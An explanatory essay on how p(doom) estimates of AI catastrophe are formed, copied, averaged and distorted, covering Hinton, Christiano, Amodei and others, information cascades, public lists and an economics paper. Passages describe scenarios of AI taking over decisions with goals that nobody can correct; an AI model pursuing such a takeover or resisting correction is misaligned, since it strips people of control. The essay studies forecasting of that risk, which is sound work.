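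Anchoring is harder to isolate with p(doom) than with the wheel, because the wheel's number had no bearing on the United Nations, but a listener may reasonably think that an AI researcher knows something about AI. If the listener's estimate moves after the researcher gives a number, some of the movement may be anchoring and some may be a sensible response to the researcher's knowledge.

### Hinton's two numbers

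Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest documented case of deference. In March 2023 an interviewer asked him to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity. According to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a forum post with the transcript, he said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and added only that it was not inconceivable.

In June 2024, in a Q&A with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he gave both figures he is now known for. His independent impression was more than 50%, and his all-things-considered view was 10 to 20%. He said he didn't usually mention the higher figure because other people thought the risk was lower.

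Hinton had already criticised Yann LeCun for not making this sort of adjustment. In November 2023, as Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again* reported, Hinton said that LeCun must be putting a big weight on his own opinion and a minuscule weight on the opinions of many equally qualified experts. LeCun replied that he just thought those experts' assumptions were wrong.

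Hinton didn't say what weights he used himself, but a simple average shows how he could have got there. Suppose his own estimate is 50% and he takes everyone else's to be 5%, the median among the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey. With a quarter of the weight on himself and three quarters on the others, the result is:

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5% = 16.25%

He would have to give his own opinion about a ninth of the weight to get 10%, and a third to get 20%. The result also depends on the method of averaging. Some forecasters prefer to average odds by multiplying rather than adding them, which gives about 10% instead of 16% with the same weights of a quarter and three quarters.

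The argument for adjusting is that Hinton has no special reason to trust his own reasoning over that of equally capable people who have looked at the same question. LeCun's reply gives the argument against it. If someone thinks they can see exactly where the others went wrong, averaging would only add that mistake to their own estimate. But Hinton's side presumably thinks it can see LeCun's mistake too, and a neutral listener can't tell from the numbers which of them has really found an error.

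It also matters whose opinions go into the average. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, another forum post, argues that people should give the field's three famous pioneers more weight than most other sources, but should give any single expert less weight on this subject than on most others. It describes a friend who sharply changed his estimate in deference to such an authority, and concludes that he changed it too much.

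Hinton's two figures answer different questions, and people who quote him have to choose between them. The If Anyone Builds It page prints only "more than 50 percent". It accurately describes this as his personal estimate but omits that he thinks the sensible figure to act on is much lower.

### Counting one opinion twice

An adjusted estimate causes problems when someone treats it as an independent opinion. If four experts' independent impressions are 50%, 5%, 5% and 5%, their average is about 16%. But if the first expert talks to the other three and reports 16% instead of 50%, a journalist who averages the four published figures gets about 8%. The result is half as large because the other three experts' views count twice, once in their own answers and once in the first expert's.

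Repetition can also push the average up. At the "Great AI Debate" seminar in spring 2024, Elon Musk said there was some chance that AI would end humanity. "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton," he said, and gave his well-known figure of 10% or 20%. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported the remark and gave Hinton's own figure at the time as 10% within the next 20 years, whereas Musk gave no time frame.

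The two men went on giving the range for different outcomes, and on one occasion Hinton credited Musk.

| When | Who | What he said | The outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Musk | 10% or 20%, agreeing with Hinton | AI ends humanity |
| June 2024 | Hinton | 10 to 20%, after weighing other people's opinions | The "existential threat" |
| October 2024 | Musk | 10 to 20% | AI "goes bad" |
| 2025 | Hinton | 10 to 20%, agreeing with Musk | AI takes control from people |

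The October figure comes from an interview in Riyadh, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) covered in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI ‘goes bad’*. The last figure comes from a CBS television interview in which Hinton said he happened "to agree with Elon Musk" and called the estimate a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. CBS News reported in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* that Hinton's concerns "echo" those of industry leaders, including Musk.

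A viewer could easily conclude that two people had separately arrived at 10 to 20%. Suppose the viewer's own estimate is 2%, and they give equal weight to themselves and each person they hear. Two separate opinions of 16% would move them to (2 + 16 + 16) / 3, or about 11%. If Musk got his figure from Hinton, they should move only to (2 + 16) / 2, or 9%. If ten people repeated Hinton's figure instead of one, counting each as a separate opinion would move the viewer close to 15%, but the correct average would still be 9%.

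Musk tied the number to Hinton when he gave it. It was at least partly a report of somebody else's estimate, and Hinton's estimate was itself an average of other people's. Musk admired Hinton, and in June 2024 called him "one of the smartest people in the world regarding AI," as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Calls Geoffrey Hinton One Of The Smartest People* reported. But Musk may still have had a view of his own. He had been warning about AI for years, and people often mention an eminent ally after making up their minds.

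### How the third person stops thinking aloud

Musk and Hinton could both have explained where their numbers came from. A cascade is worse because the people in it have information that nobody else ever hears. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) provides the standard model, in which people who are neither gullible nor eager to conform can reason correctly and still all reach the wrong conclusion.

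Suppose several people take turns saying whether a claim is true, and at the outset yes and no are equally likely. Each person has a private clue that points to the right answer two times in three, and hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them.

Ann goes first and says yes, because that is what her clue suggests. Everyone can now work out what her clue was, which makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of yes.

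Bob's clue also suggests yes, so he says yes, and the odds rise to 4 to 1. If his clue had suggested no, it would have cancelled Ann's exactly. We assume for now that someone in that position goes by their own clue and says no, so Bob's answer reveals his clue as well.

Carol has heard two yeses, but her own clue suggests no, which halves the odds of yes from 4:1 to 2:1. Yes is still more likely, so she should say yes if she wants to be right. She would also have said yes with the opposite clue, so nobody can learn anything about her clue from her answer. Dan, who is next, knows this, so he is in the same position as Carol and ignores his clue too. Everyone after him does the same, so a thousand people can say yes based on only two clues.

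Ann's and Bob's clues are each wrong one time in three, so both are wrong one time in nine. When that happens, everyone in line gives the wrong answer, even though nearly two thirds of them probably have a clue that points to the right one. Both clues are right four times in nine. The other four times in nine they disagree, and Carol is back in Ann's position. The line therefore ends up in a wrong cascade one time in five.

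Wrong cascades are more likely in the original model, because a person whose clue exactly cancels the earlier answer tosses a coin. Carol then can't be sure that Bob's yes came from his clue, but two yeses still outweigh her own no. The first two answers are now both wrong two times in nine, and the line ends in a wrong cascade two times in seven, or about 29% of the time. Anyone who relied only on their own clue would be wrong 33% of the time, so listening to the whole line helps very little. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later work, points out that an overconfident person who follows his own clue passes it on to the people behind him, so Bob would help them by being too sure of himself.

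Having a slightly better-informed person answer first can do more harm. If Ann's clue is right 70% of the time and everyone else's 67%, Bob should follow Ann even when his clue disagrees. The cascade then starts with the second answer, and the whole line relies on Ann's clue. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones. A podcast host who mentions Hinton's figure before asking for a guest's lets the guest hear the senior opinion first.

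But cascades are fragile. If one more contrary clue became public after Ann and Bob had spoken, the odds would drop to 2 to 1, and the next person whose own clue suggested no would have a reason to say so. An interview guest who explains a reason can make such a clue public, which a hundred guests who only give an answer can't.

### Why a percentage makes copying harder

Ann, Bob and Carol could only say yes or no. If they gave percentages instead, Ann would say 67% and Bob 80%. Carol would say 67% if her clue suggested no and 89% if it suggested yes, so Dan could tell which clue she had and combine it with his own in the percentage he gave. The hundredth person's percentage would reflect a hundred clues and would almost certainly be close to 0 or 100.

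A p(doom) is a percentage, so there is less reason to expect cascades than if interviewers asked "Will AI kill everyone, yes or no?" Someone who has heard 10% many times but has private reasons to worry more can say 15%.

This works only if people use the whole scale. Suppose they allow themselves only 0%, 50% and 100%. Ann's clue leaves her at either 67% or 33%, and she says 50% in both cases because it is the closest available answer. Bob learns nothing from her answer, so he also says 50%, as does everyone after him, although together they have enough clues to settle the matter. Bikhchandani and colleagues use a similar example to show that adding a middle option to a yes-or-no choice can make a group less informative. Real people use more than three figures, but not hundreds. A guest whose estimate has moved from 10% to 12% will probably still say "about 10%", and listeners won't know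 that it changed.

Some people also use the number mainly to sort one another into doomers and everyone else, which turns the percentage back into a yes or no. The model also assumes that each person has a separate clue, but people who discuss AI risk have often read the same few essays, so they could agree closely without copying anyone's number.

### Experiments on exchanging estimates

In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, five times in a row, and paid them for accuracy. Between rounds, some students saw estimates from others in their group and some did not. Those who did moved closer together and became more confident, but their group's average did not become reliably more accurate. Their agreement would have led an outsider to trust them more without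 good reason.

Researchers can look up the answer to a question about a border, but for AI catastrophe they can only record whether people change their estimates. On 11 March 2026 the physicist Greg Kestin hosted an event at Harvard with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and the audience had another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers people gave before and after the whole event.

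About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer was 40–60% beforehand and 60–80% afterwards, but the mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

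| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, and the drop among experts comes from only two people. Good arguments would move newcomers most because they had the most to learn. Anchoring on an extreme claim or deferring to the speaker would have the same effect, because newcomers had the least firm views. The title of Soares's book suggests a p(doom) close to 100%, and everyone in the room had seen it. People who had just listened to him may also have felt some pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous.

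To separate these causes, the organisers would have needed one audience that heard the arguments without any indication of how confident Soares was, and another that heard only his estimate. The ranges on the form could also have affected the answers. Only one of the seven lay below 5%, and it was labelled "very unlikely or impossible", while the middle one was labelled as roughly a coin flip. When AI researchers typed their own numbers in answer to nearly the same question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median was 5%.

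### Months of argument without agreement

An hour in a lecture hall changed some people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 alongside its survey of graduates, gave people several months. The 169 participants were experts on various risks and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political and economic events. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams where they could see one another's numbers and reasons. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts, so participants had a motive to change their teammates' minds.

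The two groups mostly failed to persuade each other. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. If each group had treated the other as equally well informed and averaged the two estimates, both would have arrived at about 1.7%.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same beliefs must end up with the same probability if each knows the other's current probability (and knows that the other knows it, and so on), even if they never explain their reasons. The participants still disagreed, so at least one of these conditions must not have held. They may have started from different beliefs about how often predictions of disaster come true, or doubted that the other side was being rational. LeCun and Hinton disagreed about assumptions, so they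 probably started from different beliefs.

The tournament doesn't rule out copying within each group. Superforecasters may have moved towards each other's estimates, and experts towards each other's, while the two groups stayed apart. The participants also had time to write out their reasons, and few people were watching. A podcast guest who hears the host's number ten seconds before answering is much more like the people who watched the wheel.

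### Matching answers that nobody copied

Paul Christiano told Bankless "10 to 20%" in April 2023, a month after Hinton had refused to be any more precise than "naught percent and 100 percent". Neither Musk nor Hinton is known to have used the 10 to 20% range before then. They could have got it from Christiano, but many people would also say "10 to 20%" if they meant "unlikely, but far too likely for comfort".

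People prefer round figures, so their answers will often match by chance. If ten people each pick at random from 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, about nine of the 45 possible pairs will agree. Two guests who both said 13.7% would raise the suspicion that one had influenced the other, but two who both say 10% do not. The best evidence that Musk relied on Hinton is that Musk named him.

Guests at the San Francisco party could recite famous people's estimates, so they had the chance to copy them, and *If Anyone Builds It* compares the way people in Silicon Valley exchange the numbers to trading baseball cards. But if most people had copied, the answers should have converged as the question spread. Instead, the answers that Khan, Kokotajlo and Hendrycks gave in 2023 ranged from 15% to more than 80%, and Hendrycks had moved away from the popular range.

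## What happens to a number after the interview?

In April 2023 Paul Christiano gave the hosts of Bankless two probabilities of doom, which made it easy to quote one without the other. The hosts had asked about a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario", according to Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023). Christiano said there was maybe a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over with many or most humans dead. He also said "overall" the chance of doom shortly after AI reached human level might be more like 50/50. The discussion lasted about two minutes of a two-hour episode, in a chapter Bankless called "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI".

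A popular blogger had attributed the same 10 to 20% range to him a month earlier, so he probably didn't make it up for the hosts.

### Christiano's own account

On 27 April, three days after the episode came out, Christiano published a post that answered several versions of the question separately. He later said he wrote it largely because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

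| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within those ten years for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity spoils its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years | 46% |

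The last figure is the sum of three others:

22% + 9% + 15% = 46%

He left out the 11% because those deaths happen in futures that the 22% already covers.

The 10 to 20% he gave on the podcast is close to the table's 11% for a takeover that kills most people, and the 50/50 he gave there is close to its 46% for any permanent disaster. People should quote him at about 10% if they count only deadly takeovers as doom, and at about 50% if they count every permanent disaster.

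Christiano warned readers not to rely on any of these numbers and told them to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, which is less precise than rounding to the nearest 10%. He might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. Only one estimate had much to do with his job, a 15% chance that AI systems built by people (rather than by other AIs) would take over, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. In reply to a reader, he added that this 15% would be more like 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover, so more than one of his estimates could be quoted as "50%".

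### One interview, opposite headlines

News outlets picked up the interview on 3 May, six days after Christiano's post. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, told readers of The Independent that Christiano saw a significant chance of the technology destroying humanity. The article quotes the 50/50 and never mentions the 10 to 20%. Most readers would have concluded that he thought everyone was as likely as not to die, but his figure for most people dying was 20%. (He was also an odd choice for "ChatGPT creator", since he had left OpenAI in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT.)

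Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023), published the same day, had the lower range in its headline but quoted both numbers in the article. Business Insider also quoted both but put 50% in its headline. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* then picked up the story from Business Insider and also had 50% in its headline.

That December, Business Insider used Christiano as an example in its explanation of p(doom), giving only his 10 to 20% estimate for AI taking over and killing most humans. Both articles drew on the same two minutes of the same podcast, but a regular reader could easily have thought that he had become much less worried since May.

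The hosts had already blurred the distinction. When Hoffman advertised the episode, he gave the 10 to 20% as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome for the human race", which sounds more like the outcome Christiano put at about 50%.

None of the reporters misquoted Christiano. A headline has room for one number, and they chose different ones. None of the articles mentions his post, which would have explained the difference, although Bove quoted an older LessWrong discussion in which Christiano explained why he left OpenAI.

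### The lists

Most people who look up somebody's p(doom) now will find it in a list. By November 2026, Wikipedia's article on the term had a table of 39 people, with columns for the figure and date and a short description of each person. Nine entries had no date. About a third had a footnote explaining the figure, and these explanations show how little the figures have in common.

| Person | Figure in the column | What the figure refers to |
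|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | >10% | Human extinction within a decade of 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist | 50% | Doom, if somebody creates a superintelligence |
| Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist | 5–50% | Any way that humans doom themselves in which AI plays a causal role |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | The range outside which he had little sympathy for an estimate of AI takeover |
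| Paul Christiano | 50% | Humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of powerful AI |

Christiano's entry is dated 3 May 2023, the day Cuthbertson's article appeared, and cites that article. An editor has since added a footnote based on Christiano's own post, with an access date of October 2026. The footnote gives the context for the 50% and adds that he put about 20% each on a takeover and on human extinction. The extinction figure is slightly off, because his 20% was for most humans dying. Readers who check the footnote can still work out roughly what he meant, but the column itself shows only 50%.

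Shane Legg's entry is much more misleading. It lists his figure as "c. 5–50%", the date as 23 May 2025, and his position as "Co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist of Google DeepMind". Legg gave that answer to Alexander Kruel in 2011, before Google owned DeepMind. The reference at the foot of the article has the correct date, 17 May 2011, and the date a Wikipedia editor retrieved the page, 23 May 2025. Somebody seems to have copied the retrieval date into the table.

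This makes a 14-year-old answer look recent. In 2011 no machine could converse like ChatGPT, and Legg may have become more or less worried since. The table also leaves out that he began with "I don't know" and was talking about extinction within a year of human-level AI.

Some other dates in the table are wrong or misleading. Jan Leike's "10–90%" is dated 12 July 2023, although he gave it in an interview that August. Fast Company published its explanation of p(doom) on 7 December 2023, but Wikipedia's reference to it has "2023-07-12", probably because an editor swapped the day and the month. Leike's date probably comes from that reference. Toby Ord's 10% has the date of an October 2023 news article about him.

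AI Impacts handles Ord better in its own table. It dates his 10% estimate to 2020 and describes the outcome as an existential catastrophe by 2120 as a result of unaligned AI. His conditional 20% has a separate row. A table can therefore preserve what a number means, but each row needs a sentence of explanation, which makes it much harder to skim for the person with the most alarming estimate.

PauseAI ranks people from the highest figure to the lowest. Its list starts with a warning that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon, which makes comparison "a bit difficult". The list places other risks between the names for comparison, including ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette (about 84%, if the player spins the cylinder each time), a gunshot wound to the chest and the yearly risk of a shark attack. These help people imagine the size of a number, but they also make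 it look like a rate measured by counting cases, as researchers can do for gunshot wounds and shark attacks.

PauseAI also had to decide where to rank people who gave ranges. Karnofsky and Leike, both at 10 to 90%, appear on either side of Emad Mostaque, who said 50%. PauseAI seems to have ranked them by the midpoint, although neither gave that number. The figure for PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is 40%, and a note explains that the "remaining 60%" is largely "we can pause". Someone who shared all his beliefs about AI but doubted that governments would agree to a pause would have to give a much higher figure.

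The May 2026 copy of the list still described Lina Khan as the head of the Federal Trade Commission and Yann LeCun as working at Meta, though both had left. Their opinions may be out of date too. LeCun's note reads "less likely than an asteroid", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, quotes him calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A nuclear war is far more likely than a giant asteroid strike, so that quote is consistent with a much higher probability.

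At least once, a list seems to have prompted a new number. In March 2024 Roman Yampolskiy wrote on social media "I am at 99.999999%" and linked to PauseAI's list. Wikipedia's table now lists his estimate as 99.9% to 99.999999%. The low end implies a one in a thousand chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the high end implies one in a hundred million.

### From a campaign's list to an economics journal

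Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, took expert estimates from PauseAI's list to illustrate a model of the risk. The paper is about AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The model divides the path to doom into four conditional probabilities:

- p₁: such AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂: it then takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
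- p₄: if its goals start out right, nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be wrong.

Doom can happen with bad goals at the start or with good goals that go wrong later, so the model adds the two:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first part is 12.5% and the second is 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. Growiec and Prettner call this scenario "Radically Agnostic" and match it to Yoshua Bengio's 20%. They do the same for eight other estimates, choosing values for the four probabilities that produce a total close to each estimate.

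The exercise shows how much a single p(doom) can hide. The table below works out the other possible endings for three of the scenarios.

| Scenario, and whose estimate it matches | Doom | The AI doesn't arrive | It arrives, and people stay in charge | It takes over, and things go well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" (Bengio) | 18.75% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" (Dario Amodei) | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% |
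| "Grok Will Know Better" (Elon Musk) | 15.2% | 0% | 20% | 64.8% |

The chances of doom are similar, but the other columns are very different. Someone who believed the Musk scenario would expect machines to run the world, probably quite well, while someone who believed the Amodei scenario would expect people to stay in charge.

Growiec and Prettner say in a note under their table that the values of the four probabilities are their own illustrations and should not be attributed to the people named. They call the experts' totals "guesstimates" and decline to predict the true p(doom). They ask how much risk a planner acting for all humanity should accept in return for faster economic growth, and how much the planner should pay to remove it. Their main conclusion, that even a small risk justifies a lot of spending on AI safety, therefore doesn't depend on whether Bengio really puts the probability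 at 20%.

The estimates still lost some of their meaning in the paper. It gives Geoffrey Hinton's as 50%, rather than the 10 to 20% that takes other people's opinions into account. It includes Sam Altman among the industry leaders who have mentioned "about 10-25%", though Wikipedia lists him only at ">0%". A footnote gives Legg's current job title and describes him, in the present tense, as quoting 5 to 50%. The footnote cites no source and Legg isn't on PauseAI's list, so it isn't clear where his estimate came from.

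Growiec and Prettner also write that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet asked experts for the four probabilities. That may be true of these exact four, but Bengio had given the ABC three components of his 20% estimate. PauseAI's list has only his total, so the paper supplies its own components.

The paper appeared in the journal *Economic Modelling*. Wikipedia's article on p(doom) now cites it, but only for its conclusion about spending, so the sourcing of the figures is not circular. Still, anyone who wants a respectable source for "Bengio, 20%" can now cite a paper in an economics journal. That paper took the number from a campaign group, which took it from an interview.

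### How Amodei's 10% or 20% became 25%

In July 2023, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the earliest figure traced here. An interviewer had asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI, without asking for a number. Fortune (2023) reported his guess that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He didn't explain what "wrong" included.

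By February 2024 both the number and the outcome had changed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported that Amodei saw a 10 to 25% chance that AI "could destroy humanity". The earlier wording, "go wrong", could also include many less severe outcomes.

In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom) on stage in Washington. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he replied, "I really hate that term," and then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* rephrased the bad outcome as a "society-ending disaster".

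His two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a merely disappointing future. He may have thought such a future impossible, but more plausibly he was dividing all outcomes into two rough groups. In that case the 25% would include outcomes much milder than extinction, and his probability of extinction could be a small part of it. We also can't tell whether he had become more worried since 2023, because although the number had risen a little, he had described the outcome differently each time.

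Wikipedia's table lists "10–25%" beside the date of the Washington event, where he said 25%. An editor seems to have combined an older range with the newer date.

### September 2026

The familiar numbers reached a much larger audience when Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, backed him publicly, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. According to Axios, many people saw the statement, made weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, as either a disastrous gaffe or deliberate fear marketing.

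Axios replied that influential people in AI had held the same position for years, citing Hinton's 10 to 20%, Musk's "as high as 20%" and Amodei's 25%. These figures show that Hubinger wasn't alone in taking the danger seriously, but the four people weren't all estimating the same thing. Hubinger estimated the chance of everyone dying within ten years, while Amodei estimated the chance of things going very badly, with no deadline. Hinton had given his range in 2025 for AI taking control from people, and Axios presented it as the chance of extinction.

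Hubinger's estimate is the most alarming of the four because of its deadline, although its percentage is the lowest. At a steady 10% a decade, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 65%. Hubinger may well expect the danger to be concentrated in the next few years, but someone comparing only the percentages would rank Hubinger as the least worried.

Axios's explainer that week also quoted Hinton repeating that such estimates are wild guesses. People who copy his number into a list usually leave out that warning.

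Axios pointed out that a 10% that expresses deep uncertainty inside a lab sounds like a safety warning outside it. The two are different, but outsiders aren't wrong to be alarmed. Suppose one airline has flown the same model a thousand times and crashed a hundred times. Another is about to fly a new model, and its engineers think there is a 10% chance that the wings have a flaw that would bring it down on its first flight. A passenger on either plane has a 10% chance of dying. After a safe landing, the risk on the old model is still 10%, but the risk from the new model's wings is gone.

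Hubinger's number is more like the one for the new model. It could fall or rise a lot as researchers learn how hard it is to control a superintelligence, and readers wouldn't see that from a list that keeps it unchanged for years. But in the week it was published, that uncertainty was no reason to treat the probability as lower than 10%.

Christiano was also in the news that week for joining OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that most people could die if that happened. As in his 2023 post, he treated the loss of control and the deaths separately, but this time Axios quoted no percentage for either.

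## Is the question worth asking?

Paul Christiano did not need a percentage to make himself understood when he warned in September 2026 that most people could die. Some of the people most worried about AI think nobody should ask for one, while others who are just as worried find the question crude but useful. Skeptics object that a p(doom) makes a guess look like a measurement.

### A number that marks a side

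Isaac King wants to reduce the risk from AI but refuses to use the term "p(doom)". In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, he complained about the ambiguity that let Ruth give four truthful answers, and he also thought that giving a number makes the case for AI risk less persuasive. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea that AI will kill everyone odd, so someone who hears them together is likely to reject both. People managed to warn the world about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids while mostly keeping their probabilities in academic work. King suggested getting friends used to percentages on harmless subjects ("60% I'll go to the party tonight") and telling general audiences simply that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology".

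He admitted that this was speculation, based on a lot of arguing on Twitter. Jacob Coxon used almost the same phrase in his widely read resignation post, although people probably read it more because of his job than because of his wording.

A commenter objected that if you only say AI is risky, people will reply that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, which is hard to answer without saying how risky AI is. King accepted this, but pointed out that the other person would then be the one who brought up probability.

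King also thought that a high p(doom) had become a way to show that you belong, and that the word "doomer" lumps people with different opinions together, so critics can dismiss them all as soon as one makes a bad argument. The same commenter replied that believing AI might kill everyone marks people out far more than the abbreviation does. That is probably true, but wanting to belong can still change the number people give. Someone who wants to fit in at a party where everyone says 50% has a reason to say 40% instead of 4%. They would have much less to adjust if they only said "I'm worried."

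Eliezer Yudkowsky dislikes the social side of p(doom) as much as King does. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his complaint, which surprised the post's writer, who had assumed that Yudkowsky more or less coined the term. Yudkowsky said he had spent two decades yelling at people to stop using parties to trade made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, and that just as they seemed to listen, they invented p(doom) to trade instead. He compared its social role to that of an astrological sign. He also thought that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that forcing an intuition into a number can distort the intuition.

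A commenter told Yudkowsky that p(doom) was a predictable result of his April Fools' Day post "Death with Dignity", which measured humanity's chances in log-odds. He replied that the post was about changes in log-odds and never gave an absolute number. On a log-odds scale, every doubling of the odds of survival counts as equal progress, whether from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 or from 1:1 to 2:1. People can therefore use the scale to compare two projects without agreeing on how likely doom is.

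The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer his p(doom), saying that he wasn't very confident in his answer and that the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. The LessWrong post suggests a compromise of giving a range no narrower than you can justify. Its writer prefers even a wide range to "very unlikely", because people mean different things by those words.

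### Forecasting something people control

Yudkowsky's first objection was that a useful p(doom) has to depend on what people do. Suppose a smoker thinks her chance of getting lung cancer is 15% if she keeps smoking and 5% if she stops. If she is equally likely to do either, her overall estimate is 10%. That is a good forecast, but it doesn't show how much her risk depends on whether she stops.

Forecasts about AI can also change what people do. A chief executive who predicts that rivals won't slow down gives them less reason to do so, because the prediction tells them not to expect cooperation. A low number can also do harm. Sundar Pichai's optimism depended on people working together against a high risk. If he had expressed it as a p(doom) of 5%, some listeners might have concluded that nobody needed to act, which would have undermined his reason for giving that number.

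The usual reply is that a forecast already accounts for what people will probably do, and that hardly anyone can change the risk much. A blogger who campaigns every day for a treaty might lower it by a thousandth of a percentage point, so she can give the same p(doom) whether or not she campaigns. But this reply fails for people as powerful as Chuck Schumer or Sam Altman. Interviewers should ask such guests for two numbers, one if governments and companies carry on as they are and one if they do what the guest recommends.

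Politics seems to affect people's estimates. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week project on why people disagree about AI risk, with 11 people who were worried about it and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention since GPT-4. Those three may not have changed their opinion of the technology at all.

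Yudkowsky suggested a different question: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Commenters criticized it, asking whose policy he meant, why it had to be the minimum, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. One complained that the answer, like a p(doom), is "downstream of whatever actually matters", because it depends on how someone expects AI to develop. But another had made no progress in an argument about free speech until he described the rules he wanted for social media, and then he and the other person quickly agreed.

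### Are the numbers too unreliable for governments?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such probabilities, though they do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by counting similar events, using a reliable theory or pointing to a good forecasting record.

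There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so people have tried counting animal extinctions, economic revolutions and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn much from these about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

A theory can help scientists estimate the probability of an event that nobody has observed. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from those to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI.

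That leaves the forecaster's record, and Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters to show how little it reveals about skill at forecasting rare events. Forecaster F knows the true probability of everything. G does too, but never says less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million disaster. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each would need about a hundred million forecasts before F was 95% likely to have the better score under a standard scoring rule.

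The number is so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If both forecast the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough. Around 1,000 of those events would have a true probability below 1%, and about five of these would happen, while G's forecasts would imply ten. But 100,000 is still far more forecasts than a person could make about rare events, and the institute's 2022 tournament had only 172 questions.

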